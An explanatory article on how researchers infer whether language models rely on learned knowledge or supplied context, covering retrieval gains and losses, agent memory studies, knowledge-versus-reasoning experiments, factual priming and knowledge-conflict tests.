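# Inferring what a language model relies on by adding or removing retrieved knowledge and worked examples

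## What do these tests measure, and what would count as reliance?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well across a very large collection of documents. They usually leave the weights unchanged after that. When someone asks the trained model for the capital of Germany, the answer may come from the weights, since many training documents mention Berlin. What a model can produce from its weights alone, with nothing relevant in the prompt, is its parametric knowledge. The answer may instead come from the context, which is all the text the model receives at the time of the question, including instructions, passages and examples. The two sources are never fully separate, because a model needs its weights even to process a passage.

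Researchers often want to know which of the two a model relies on. A popular way to find out is to add or remove something in the context and see how the score changes.

One common addition to the prompt is a passage relevant to the question. In retrieval augmentation, a search program finds the passage in a collection such as Wikipedia and adds it to the prompt. A test with relevant source text in the prompt is open-book, and one without it is closed-book. Another common addition is a set of in-context examples, also called demonstrations or few-shot examples, which are solved instances of the task placed before the question. For instance, a prompt might give three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word for the model to translate. A worked example shows the steps of the solution as well as the answer. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before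 its final answer. It adds no outside text, but the model can build on what it has already written.

How much each source can contribute depends on the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes tasks that a model can do using only the question and its weights, such as naming a country's currency, from tasks that require it to analyze a supplied text, such as detecting hate speech in a paragraph.

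Reading the training data or the weights would be more direct, but people outside the company usually can't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average developer's transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas. Even when the weights are public, they are billions of unlabelled numbers. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a model's abilities are usually judged from its outputs on carefully designed prompts. Asking the same questions with and without an aid is an attractive diagnostic shortcut because it takes little effort and works on any model that accepts text.

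### The gain, and what an average hides

The basic quantity is the gain:

gain = score with the aid − score without the aid, on the same questions

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each question contributes +1 (the aid came with a new right answer), −1 (a right answer went wrong) or 0. So the gain is also

gain = (answers gained − answers lost) ÷ number of questions

and it can be negative.

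How much an aid improves a score depends on both the aid and the model. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), a test of 250 questions on nuclear fusion, one retrieval system raised the score of the small model Gemma 4 from 34.7 to 48.5, but that of the much stronger GPT-5.4 only from 63.2 to 63.9. Blum, Hsu and colleagues analyze this dependence theoretically in *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*, treating a model's knowledge as a network of n linked points and each retrieval step as a request for one more true link. If the network is in small disconnected pieces, connecting two points takes on the order of √n requests. Past a certain density of correct links, a number of requests that doesn't grow with n is enough on average.

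Aids also affect one another. The interaction between two aids is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. One way to divide the credit among aids is to use the Shapley value, which is an aid's average contribution over every order in which the aids could be added.

Suppose now that two models each answer 100 questions, and that a passage raises both from 60 right to 70. Model A gains 10 answers and loses none:

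| Model A | Right with passage | Wrong with passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without passage | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong without passage | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Model B gains 25 and loses 15:

| Model B | Right with passage | Wrong with passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without passage | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong without passage | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

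The totals are identical for the two models, and the two averages depend only on those totals. But 10 verdicts changed for model A and 40 for model B. Interpreting the ten-point gain as "the passage matters for a tenth of the questions" would be correct for A but would understate the share for B by a factor of four.

Pairing also affects how sure one can be that there is any gain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the standard error of the gain from the difference on each question, as √(variance of the differences ÷ number of questions). That comes to about 3 points for model A and 6.3 for model B, so the 95% intervals run from roughly +4 to +16 for A and from −2 to +22 for B. An analyst with only the two averages would have to use a standard error of 6.7 points for both models, and could not tell that the evidence for a gain is stronger for A than for B.

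McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the answers that changed. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that this is because pairs that agree carry no information about a difference. If the passage made no difference on average, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Model A's result would then be like getting ten heads in ten coin tosses, which happens by chance about once in a thousand tries, while Model B's would be like getting 25 heads in 40, which is unremarkable.

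Losses of this kind are common in real results. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 roughly 14,000 questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, with and without one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph. The model was right both times on 24% of the questions and wrong both times on 49%. Adding the paragraph corrected a wrong answer on 17% and made a right answer wrong on 10%, a net gain of 7 points. The paragraph contained the correct answer for 88% of the questions it corrected but only 14% of those it made wrong, so bad retrieval probably explains most of the harm. Similarly, in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), letting models read extra paragraphs across 6,000 questions made 211 inexact answers exact and 83 exact answers inexact, a net gain of 2.13 points.

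Some of the changes, though, are unrelated to the aid, because models often give different answers to an identical prompt. If a model gets a question right half the time, two runs will differ in correctness half the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that in paired comparisons this run-to-run noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Chance flips go both ways, so they tend to cancel in the average but inflate the counts of both gains and losses. Adding 15 chance flips in each direction to model A's table would produce exactly model B's. Researchers can measure this noise by running the unaided condition twice and counting how many answers change, or reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the results.

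### Sorting the changes: a study of agent memory

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, classified the effect of an agent's memory on each answer by comparing answers given with and without it. An agent is a model that works through tasks over many steps, and its memory is a store of text from earlier sessions. A search program retrieves entries from this store and adds them to the prompt. They used LoCoMo, a test with questions about ten long conversations between two people. GPT-5-mini answered 1,540 of the questions once with five retrieved entries and once with none, and a language model acting as judge compared both answers with the correct one. The memory was beneficial if it improved the answer and harmful if it worsened it. If the answer changed but was no more or less correct, the effect was neutral, and if the answer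 stayed the same, the memory counted as ignored. In the tables above, beneficial and harmful correspond to the gained and lost cells, while neutral and ignored split the unchanged cells by whether the model gave a different answer.

In the best set-up, 79.0% of cases were beneficial and 6.6% were ignored. The remaining 14.4% were harmful or neutral, but the paper does not report how many were harmful. Accuracy with memory in that set-up was 81.1%, so if "beneficial" means wrong without memory and right with it, only about 2% of the questions were right both ways. This case is unusually clean because the questions concern details of two people's lives, and the model had little other information to use.

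The label "ignored" is harder to take literally. An unchanged answer may mean that the model didn't use the memory, that the memory led to an answer the model would have given anyway, or that the entries held nothing useful. When 29.4% of retrieved entries were relevant, the ignored rate was 6.6%; in a set-up where only 10.6% were relevant, it was 29.2%. These figures suggest that a good part of what the label measures is the quality of the search.

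The prompt with memory also included an instruction to try to answer even if the entries fell short, while the prompt without memory included an instruction to report a lack of information if the model could not answer. This difference could account for some of the benefit. A tighter comparison would keep the instructions fixed and supply placebo context, which is text that matches the aid in length or form but lacks its useful content.

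*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) counts non-use more strictly, by looking only at cases where the retrieved text contained the correct value. In its hardest setting, the agent acted on the value in 30 of the 55 such cases.

Even an action that matches the memory does not prove that the agent used it. As Xu, Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Delivered, Not Used*, the agent may already have had the same information elsewhere in its context. In the 8,000 recorded attempts at software repair tasks they examined, memory changed the success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, less than the variation between baseline runs. According to a model used as a judge, agents left 51–80% of the relevant entries unused, depending on the memory system. Yet 23.2% of the attempts in which memory did help still failed. A near-zero gain in the success rate can therefore occur whether or not agents use the memory.

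### Four claims that a score can seem to support

People draw at least four conclusions from results like these: that the model can reach the answer without the source, that it used the source to produce this particular answer, that it has or lacks some knowledge or ability, and that it understands the subject.

The claim that a model can reach the answer without the source is the easiest to test, since one closed-book run may settle it. *RECON* (2026), a test of agent memory, put all 1,604 of its questions to three models with no source material and removed 190 (11.8%) that several models answered correctly. Such a filter helps against contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data. A related check is the partial-input baseline, the score when the tester withholds part of the input that should be needed, for instance by showing the answer options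 without the question. But a correct answer without the source shows only that the model has some other way to reach it, which may be a guess. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models could often infer a nationality from a name, and tended to answer "red" when asked for a colour.

Reliance is causal, so a model's answer relies on a source to the degree that changing the source would change the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" and correctly cites a document saying so. The model may still have produced the answer from its weights and then searched for a document that matched.

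This is why a question answered correctly both with and without help does not show which source the model used. There are 60 such questions for model A and 45 for model B. In the GPT-3 experiment they made up 24% of the total, and for 83% of them the retrieved paragraph contained the answer, so either source would usually have been enough. One way to separate the two sources is to edit the passage so that it contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, which creates a knowledge conflict. Removing the passage doesn't separate them, because the model can still answer from its weights. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B with such edits. The model followed the false passage in 191 of 220 cases where it could have produced the true value unaided, so having the knowledge was a poor guide to whether it would use it.

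Claims about what a model knows must also distinguish encoding (the weights store the fact) from recall (the model can produce it when asked). *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines both by behaviour. A model encodes a fact if it usually gives the correct answer in at least one of two tasks that reproduce the original Wikipedia text up to where the answer would appear. It knows the fact only if it usually answers all four differently phrased questions correctly, including two that run in the reverse direction. By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts tested, but without chain of thought they fail to recall 25–33%.

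Whether a model produces a fact it has learned can depend on how the request is worded. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model that had learned a set of capitals produced them with an accuracy of 0.002 when the request ended in a colon and 0.814 when it ended in "is". A wrong closed-book answer is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. An aid that corrects the answer may have taught the model something, or it may have worked by elicitation, bringing out an ability the model already had. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test uses elicitation. It adds text that does not contain the answer, so a correct response counts as evidence that the answer is stored in the weights.

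Understanding requires more than any of this, and researchers disagree on how much more. A model that understands something should at least be able to cope with a rewording, a consequence it has not seen spelled out, or an unfamiliar case. Song and colleagues describe failures in which performance looks adequate but is unstable under minor variations. If a question asks only for a date, a model that copies the date from a passage gets the same mark as one that could also say what must have happened before it.

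## Does a gain from supplied facts show that the model lacked them?

Researchers often sort a model's errors into gaps in knowledge and failures of reasoning by supplying the relevant facts for questions it answered wrongly. If the model then answers correctly, they infer that it didn't have those facts. If it still answers wrongly, they infer that it can't reason with them.

The strongest argument that a gain from supplied facts shows missing knowledge works by elimination. A hard question usually requires both facts and reasoning. Putting the facts in the prompt gives them to every model, so differences in knowledge should disappear. Any improvement must then come from the facts, and any remaining errors from the model's reasoning. This argument holds only if the added text helps only by supplying facts, a model that benefits from a fact did not already have it, and a model can use any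 fact in its prompt.

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, an early large study, tested models on PopQA, a set of questions generated from the public fact database Wikidata. The researchers measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Without a retrieved paragraph, GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular ones. Size made little difference on these less popular questions, where GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion. Yet a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on them when given retrieved paragraphs. The researchers concluded that models memorise popular facts much better than rare ones, and that retrieval can make up for what they have not memorised.

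### Experiments that try to separate knowledge from reasoning

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, apply the inference to science questions with a framework called KRUX. A source model answers a question and writes out its chain of thought. Another model, usually DeepSeek-R1, turns that reasoning into a list of "knowledge ingredients", which are general statements that make sense without the question. For one arithmetic problem, the ingredients included that a gallon equals 16 cups. The researchers place the list before the question, give both to the model under test, and average its score over five random orderings of the list.

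The ingredients must not give away the answer. Li and colleagues inspected the lists from 300 reasoning traces and found none that revealed an answer, referred to details of the question or added anything missing from the trace. They also gave each model the ingredients from its own reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.2% with these ingredients and 35.3% with the question alone. Li and colleagues took the similar scores as further evidence that the ingredients did not contain answers.

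The main experiment used ingredients from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Li and colleagues tested two small models, and versions of each that they had trained further on R1's worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. These were the scores on GPQA, in percent:

| Model | Question alone | With R1's ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning training | 40.8 | 54.5 |
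| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning training | 39.4 | 54.7 |

For both models, the ingredients helped more than the reasoning training did. The trained versions kept a lead of 7 to 11 points when all versions had the same ingredients, which suggests that the training improved something besides the supply of facts. By the standard inference, the larger gain from the ingredients shows a shortage of knowledge, and the 45% of questions that the trained versions still got wrong with the ingredients show the limits of their reasoning.

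*FinEval-KR* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) supplied knowledge in stages. The researchers wrote 200 finance problems that each require a single formula. The first prompt contained only the problem, the second added the variables and their values, and the third also added the formula. Irrelevant text in the first two prompts made them as long as the third.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
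| Problem only | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| Problem and variable values | 72.4% | 80.5% |
| Problem, variable values and formula | 85.9% | 92.5% |

In the table, each model scores about 28 points lower without the knowledge. Dou and colleagues concluded that knowledge is necessary for solving such problems but not sufficient, since GPT-4o still got 7.5% wrong with all of it supplied.

They then built this idea into a benchmark of 9,782 questions. When a model makes a mistake, a second model acting as judge finds the first wrong step and lists the knowledge that step requires. The first model receives this knowledge and tries again. If it now succeeds, or goes wrong only at a later step, the original error counts as a lack of knowledge. If it goes wrong at the same step, the error counts as a lack of reasoning ability. GPT-4o answered 68.5% of the questions correctly. Based on its published scores,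 about 15% of all questions were classed as knowledge failures and 16% as reasoning failures.

### A supplied fact may only be a reminder

A model may encode a fact in its weights but fail to recall it, so it is doubtful that a model simply has or lacks a fact, as both experiments assume. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile to measure how often this failure occurs. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions: two that test encoding, four that test knowledge, and multiple-choice versions of those four. They tested 13 models with and without chain of thought and collected eight answers to each question, more than four million in all.

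The score for a question q is the share of gradable answers that are correct:

g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model passes a question if g(q) > 0.5. As before, the model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two questions that include the original text, and knows the fact if it passes all four questions that do not. The original text is typically about 100 words long, and the model either completes the cut-off sentence or answers a question in its place. If the source includes the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct knowledge question might be "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and a reverse one might be "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

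The encoding test always excludes chain of thought, so that the model has less chance to work out the answer from other facts. The knowledge test runs both with and without it. Together the results give five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without chain of thought | Known with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
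| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In the strongest models, only 2–5% of the facts in WikiProfile were not encoded, but the models could not recall 25–33% without chain of thought and still failed on 11–12% with it. If someone supplied such a model with every fact it could not recall without chain of thought, only about one in ten of those facts would be missing from its weights. The model would already have encoded the rest, though supplying them might improve its answers just as much.

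Part of the gap between encoding and knowing arises because a model must pass all four knowledge questions to count as knowing a fact. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 75% of the time. But a gap remains under an easier standard. Among the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it recalled 82.9% when the questions ran in the original direction and 74% when they ran in reverse. In the multiple-choice versions, where the answer appeared among the options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models. The models could recognise the connection but often could not produce the answer themselves.

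These results also suggest that rare facts in PopQA may be difficult because models store them but fail to recall them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Most of the difference was in recall, since it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-3 may still have lacked the rare facts it missed. Smaller models do lack many facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts in WikiProfile, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. WikiProfile also covers only facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in training more reliably than most sources.

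Chain of thought adds no outside information, so it can help check whether a missing answer was in the weights. In models trained to use it, chain of thought recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts that they did not encode. The difference would probably be smaller if the models were mainly guessing or deducing the answers, although a model that lacks a fact may also lack the facts that would help deduce it.

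In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that facts can work as reminders. They let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason about short factual questions, extracted the facts it mentioned, and removed any statement that directly linked the question to the correct answer or to the model's own answer. They then switched reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model found correct answers considerably more often with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. Every fact had come from the model's own weights, so the gain could not be due to new knowledge.

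In one example, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". With a list of the earlier kings, which it had produced itself, it correctly answered Birendra. With meaningless text, it named the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, by analogy with the way thinking of one idea helps people remember related ones. Their filter left in some statements that mentioned the answer without presenting it as the answer, so part of the average gain may come from seeing the right name. There was an earlier hint of the same effect in PopQA, where GPT-3 improved considerably when it first wrote its own background passage, while smaller models improved little or not at all.

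Li and colleagues note that R1's ingredients may supply new facts or may help a model find facts it already has, so they designed a further test. They took ingredients from versions of the small models that they had trained only on mathematics, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and gave the questions to both the original and the trained models. The scores were almost the same. On ingredients from GPQA questions, for instance, the original Qwen scored 72.3% and the trained version 73.0%. So the training had added few of these facts. But the original Qwen scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro, another set of science questions, when its prompt included the trained version's ingredients, compared with 59.0% when it included its own.

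This is good evidence that reasoning training helps a model recall relevant facts, but weaker evidence that the model already knew each fact that helped it. Qwen got more than a quarter of the GPQA quiz wrong, so some of the ingredients may have been new to it, and recognising a statement among several options is easier than recalling it. The quiz also did not cover R1's ingredients, which produced the largest gains. For models of this size, those gains probably came from a mixture of new facts and facts the model already knew, but the scores do not show how much each contributed.

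The same problem affects tests that vary the amount of reasoning instead of the supply of facts. Li and colleagues also selected 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini answered wrongly at low reasoning effort and correctly at high effort. They assumed the model had access to the same knowledge in both settings, so only the reasoning differed. But extra chain of thought also improves recall. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, it did not clearly help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones. The problem is probably small for Li and colleagues' questions, since 1,172 of them involve numbers and human reviewers attributed 90% of a sample of the failures to reasoning.

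### Supplied facts can contain part of the solution

Even when a supplied fact is new to the model, it may raise the score partly because it has already been picked out as relevant. Deciding which facts matter is a large part of solving a hard problem. A physics student given only the three laws needed for a problem has had more help than one given the whole textbook. KRUX gives the tested model this kind of help, because its ingredients come from a stronger model's reasoning about the same question, where the relevant facts have already been selected.

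The gain also depends on how the facts are worded. In two tests on GPQA, Qwen was given ingredients extracted from the same R1 reasoning. Compared with using its own ingredients, it gained 13.0 points when R1 did the extraction and 8.5 points when a Qwen3 model did. Qwen's knowledge was the same both times, so the size of the gain can't directly measure what it lacked.

Some of the ingredients are also close to conclusions. One GPQA question describes a gene therapy that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures is not involved: a lariat, antisense, R-loops or a polyA tail. R1's nine ingredients include a statement about each of the four, among them that R-loops "are not directly involved in spliceosome-mediated splicing", the process that the therapy alters, and that adding a polyA tail is unrelated to skipping. A model with this list has only two options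 left to compare. Qwen's own list for the same question goes further and includes the statement that the therapy's method does not involve R-loops.

Giving models their own ingredients would not reveal such a leak. If Qwen's ingredients contain an answer, it is the one Qwen already reached, so reading it again would leave the score about the same, whether or not the answer was correct. But an answer hidden in R1's ingredients would often be better than Qwen's own and would raise Qwen's score.

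As another check, Li and colleagues mixed the ingredients for each MMLU-Pro question with those for five other questions in the same subject. Qwen's gain fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. They argue that the gains would have shrunk more if the ingredients had been steps towards a particular answer. But the prompt still included the original ingredients and any hints they contained. Supplying *only* the ingredients from the other questions would show how much general knowledge of the subject helps.

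In the finance experiment, the supplied "knowledge" includes an intermediate result. One problem describes an investor who put 50,000 yuan into a fund at the beginning of 2022 and had 67,000 yuan on April 7, 2025. It also mentions several irrelevant figures, such as the fund's dividend yield, and asks for the compound annual growth rate. The prompt with variable values gives the starting value, the final value and the number of years, which it sets at 3. The expected answer then follows:

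(67,000 ÷ 50,000)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 10.2%

The exact period is about 3.26 years, which would give 9.4%. The added line therefore specifies which figures to ignore and how to round the time. Neither is a fact about finance, and a model that had fully learned the formula could still benefit from both.

Supplying the variable values raised Qwen's score by 14.4 points and GPT-4o's by 16.0. Supplying the formula raised them by another 13.5 and 12.0. More than half of the total gain therefore came from information that was already in the problem or that the model could have worked out from it. Only the formula tests knowledge in the ordinary sense, and even then it may have reminded the model of something it already knew.

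The larger benchmark has a similar difficulty, because the judge chooses the missing knowledge after seeing the model's mistake and the correct solution. In one example, a model used an annual interest rate where it needed a monthly one. The judge listed the missing knowledge as the rule that fixed monthly payments require the monthly rate, but a reminder of that rule would also help a student who knew it and had been careless. The procedure also doesn't check how often the model succeeds when it tries again without help. Since the models' answers vary from run to run, some second attempts would succeed anyway, and the original errors would be counted as gaps in knowledge.

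### Errors that persist are not always errors of reasoning

The absence of a gain is also hard to interpret, because a model may fail to use the right facts in its prompt, and the longer prompt may itself do harm. *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022) separated some of these possibilities by comparing two conditions on science questions. In the first, the model had to combine several statements. To classify Phobos, for example, it needed the facts that Phobos orbits Mars, that Mars is a planet and that moons orbit planets. In the second, one sentence stated outright that Phobos is a kind of moon.

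Flan-T5-xxl, a model with 11 billion parameters, scored 51.8 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the expected answer when it had to combine statements. It scored only 59.7 when the prompt included the conclusion, so most of the shortfall remained even with almost nothing left to reason about.

To find out why, the researchers read 50 answers that Flan-T5 had given with the conclusion in its prompt. In 18% of them, the answer had no basis in the supplied sentence, even though the sentence was relevant. Another 32% were correct but scored low because of their wording. Another model, for instance, lost marks for answering "cooler than the sun" where the expected answer was "cooler". Many of the remaining errors were therefore not failures of reasoning.

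BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that the search program was responsible for more failures than the language model, Flan-T5. The search program missed at least one necessary statement for nearly 85% of 340 questions, and Flan-T5 answered 19% of those correctly. When the search found every necessary statement, the model answered 34% correctly. Some of the other 66% were presumably due to the model not using the text or to strict marking, rather than to faulty reasoning.

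Supplied text can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 correctly answered that George H.W. Bush attended Yale. When the search program added a passage about his presidential library, which is on Texas A&M University's campus, the model changed its answer to Texas A&M. The model had the necessary knowledge, and the question required hardly any reasoning.

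Models also differ in how well they use the facts they are given. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, asked models each question ten times and selected the questions whose answers disagreed most. A second model compared the answers and named the fact or concept that seemed to be missing, and a web search supplied a short explanation of it. On physics questions, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 29.6% to 72.2%, but raised that of the much weaker Llama 3 8B only from 28.3% to 34.8%. GPT-4o probably gained more because it made better use of the explanations, not because it knew less physics, although the two models were answering different sets of questions.

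Nan and colleagues then examined 20 physics and 20 chemistry questions. After receiving the explanation, the model still got 12 of the physics questions and 11 of the chemistry questions wrong. They attribute these errors mainly to lapses in logic and to long calculations, but acknowledge that models sometimes fail to understand the added passage, partly because its length obscures the key fact. In one chemistry problem, the "missing knowledge" was how to do stoichiometric calculations in acid-base reactions. Over ten attempts, the model confused an amount with a concentration, chose the wrong limiting reagent, made arithmetic mistakes and misused a formula. Knowing how to do such a calculation is partly factual knowledge and partly skill, so there may be no correct way to assign these errors to one or the other.

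## When a passage contradicts what the model learned, which does it follow?

Suppose a prompt includes a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. If a model answers "Germany" when asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the answer could have come from the passage or from the model's weights. If a researcher changes "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage, the reply shows which source the model followed.

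A test of this kind usually has four steps:

1. Ask the question closed-book and record the answer.
2. Write or edit a passage so that it supports a different answer.
3. Ask the question again with this passage in the prompt.
4. Count the replies that match the closed-book answer (memory answers), those that match the passage (passage answers), and those that match neither.

The usual summary is the memorisation ratio:

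memorisation ratio = memory answers ÷ (memory answers + passage answers)

If 100 conflicts produce 20 memory answers, 50 passage answers and 30 others, the ratio of memory answers to memory and passage answers combined is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. The ratio would be the same with 2 memory answers, 5 passage answers and 93 others, so the number of other answers matters too.

### From swapped names to convincing passages

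The Taiwan example comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues' *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They trained versions of T5, an early language model, to answer questions from a supplied passage, then replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same type. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorisation ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

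Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. They did not also ask them without the passage, so the model could have read some of the answers there instead of remembering them. In one of their experiments, the ratio was 27.1% for new questions whose answers had appeared in training and 1.5% for those whose answers had not. The second figure may be low because the model often had no remembered answer for the passage to contradict.

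They also examined 40 of the replies that matched neither source. Nearly half had no basis in the passage. For instance, when the passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another fifth gave the answer from memory or from the passage in different words. Even when the researchers only replaced a name with a synonym, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", at least 15% of replies matched neither version, so some of the disruption came from the editing itself rather than from a contradiction.

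Swapping names can also leave clues to the original answer. A passage saying that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument still points to Washington. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore used entire passages written by ChatGPT. They first asked each model for its closed-book answer and a supporting explanation, then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer. Some of these passages supported the correct answer, because the researchers kept questions that the model had got wrong. A separate program checked that each explanation and passage supported its intended answer. The researchers also discarded questions on which the model changed its answer after reading its own explanation.

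With simple name swaps, the models often kept their original answers. With the coherent passages, they usually gave them up. These are the memorisation ratios on PopQA, in percent, for different mixtures of passages that agreed with or contradicted the model's closed-book answer:

| Model | Two contradicting | One of each | Two of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 43.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 65.4 | 75.4 |
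| Llama 2 7B | 2.6 | 58.4 | 65.1 |

Xie and colleagues call the preference for agreeing passages confirmation bias, but when ChatGPT was given one agreeing and one contradicting passage, its ratio was below the 50% expected from random choice. Passage order also affected Llama 2, whose ratio was 33.3% when the agreeing passage came first and 82.8% when it came last, whereas GPT-4's ratio hardly changed. The ratio from a test with several passages can therefore depend on their order as well as on the model's memory.

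### Newer models and longer reasoning

Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, writes that models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned. Others find that models follow such context too readily. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt included a highly plausible contradiction. The same paper attributes most of the difference between Longpre's and Xie's results to the quality of the passages.

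Most of these tests ask for a single fact. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use contradicting facts as steps in longer reasoning. Its benchmark, TRACK, has 500 questions each on Wikipedia facts, programming and mathematics. A model needs several facts to answer a question such as where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. The researchers asked the model about each fact ten times and classed the fact as unknown if the correct answer was not the most common reply. They then added each unknown fact to the prompt, so any contradiction was between correct text and a mistaken memory.

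The table gives the percentage of correct final answers without and with the added facts, for three models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Wikipedia | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 32.6 → 34.0 | 29.3 → 27.1 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 26.8 → 91.6 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 85.0 → 87.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8 → 93.7 | 48.0 → 49.2 | 94.0 → 98.7 |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that correct facts often help little and can do harm. That is true of Llama, but the other two models improved greatly on the Wikipedia questions. The small gains in programming and mathematics are weak evidence that models resist facts that contradict what they learned, because the models had already learned more of the facts in those areas and so received fewer new ones.

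An unknown fact also doesn't always create a conflict. A model that names a different wrong prime minister each time, or replies that it doesn't know, has no consistent answer for the prompt to contradict. For most unknown facts, almost none of the ten replies were correct, but this doesn't show whether the wrong replies agreed. TRACK therefore measures a mixture of correcting errors and filling gaps.

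A correct final answer doesn't show that the model used the new facts either. With the facts supplied, GPT-4.1-mini answered 93.7% of the Wikipedia questions correctly, but it gave both a correct answer and written reasoning consistent with every required fact on only 70.8%. Some of the other correct answers may have been coincidences. For example, when asked where the prime minister's spouse was born, a model that has the wrong prime minister will still answer correctly if the two prime ministers' spouses were born in the same city. GPT-4.1-mini may also have used some facts without writing them down.

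Models can also fail to find the relevant fact. When the researchers put the missing facts for all 500 Wikipedia questions in one prompt, Qwen-3 1.7B gave a correct answer with consistent reasoning on 22.2% of the questions, down from 83.6%. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%.

### When the documents disagree with each other

*Memory vs. Context* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between retrieved documents from conflicts between the context and the weights. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) studied the first kind by giving two very small models pairs of documents with incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the release of the first Pokémon game. Even when instructed to describe any disagreement, Qwen 0.8B acknowledged the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 replies. Most of its other replies gave one document's answer. Measurements inside the model also tracked which document it would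 follow.

The model could have used what it had already learned to choose between the two documents, so Assefa and Cho added a closed-book audit. They asked the same questions without the documents and compared each reply with the two documents' answers. Of 1,386 usable questions, the model gave the correct answer to 175, the false answer to 34 and neither answer to 1,131. The other 46 replies were ambiguous. Assefa and Cho note that a model's failure to recall an answer does not prove that it lacks the knowledge.

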